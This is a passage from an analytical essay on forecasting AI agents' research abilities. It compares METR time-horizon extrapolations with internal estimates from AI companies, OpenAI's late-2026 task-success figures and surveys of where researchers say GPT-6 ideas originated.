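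Sceptics point to how agents perform without that help. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside two AI companies to estimate 80% time horizons on real research tasks. The estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's chart give values 41 and 33 times as high. Some of the gap comes from measurement, because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project might need only a tenth as long. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times.

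Naam also argues that the real horizon is growing much more slowly than the charts predict. OpenAI's November 2026 update to its report on research acceleration seems at first to contradict him. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A rough calculation reconciles the two. If we fit METR's type of curve to those two groups of tasks in each month, we get:

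| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

So the agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, but hardly more dependable on short ones. The first row gives some support to optimists, while the second gives some to Naam. The calculation uses only two points for each month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of those points, so the exact doubling times mean little. The tasks may have changed too, because researchers tend to hand over harder work as the agents improve. But if the pattern is real, it undermines the assumption that a higher standard of reliability adds only a fixed delay.

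The November results also vary a lot by type of work. Working alone, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that the agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tested six models on the organisation's own work. None met its standard for employees, including the two that lead its general index of capabilities.

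These results give good reason to doubt that an agent with a benchmark horizon of a week can do a week of ordinary work. They are weaker evidence on whether judgement is a separate component, because a low success rate can come from bad code or a misunderstood request as easily as from a poor choice of direction. For example, the agents failed three times out of four at writing code for running models, which is a well-defined job compared with choosing a research programme.

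OpenAI's researchers gave more direct evidence when they described where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. They mostly credited people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training said all the main ideas came from people. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than Codex at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

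Researchers may give themselves too much credit, and it is unclear who originated an idea that emerges from a long conversation. But OpenAI could ask researchers the same question after every new model, and have someone who doesn't know their answers trace a few of the ideas through its records. If the share of ideas that began with a model rose steadily as models improved at bounded tasks, forecasters would have some reason to extend their curves to research judgement.
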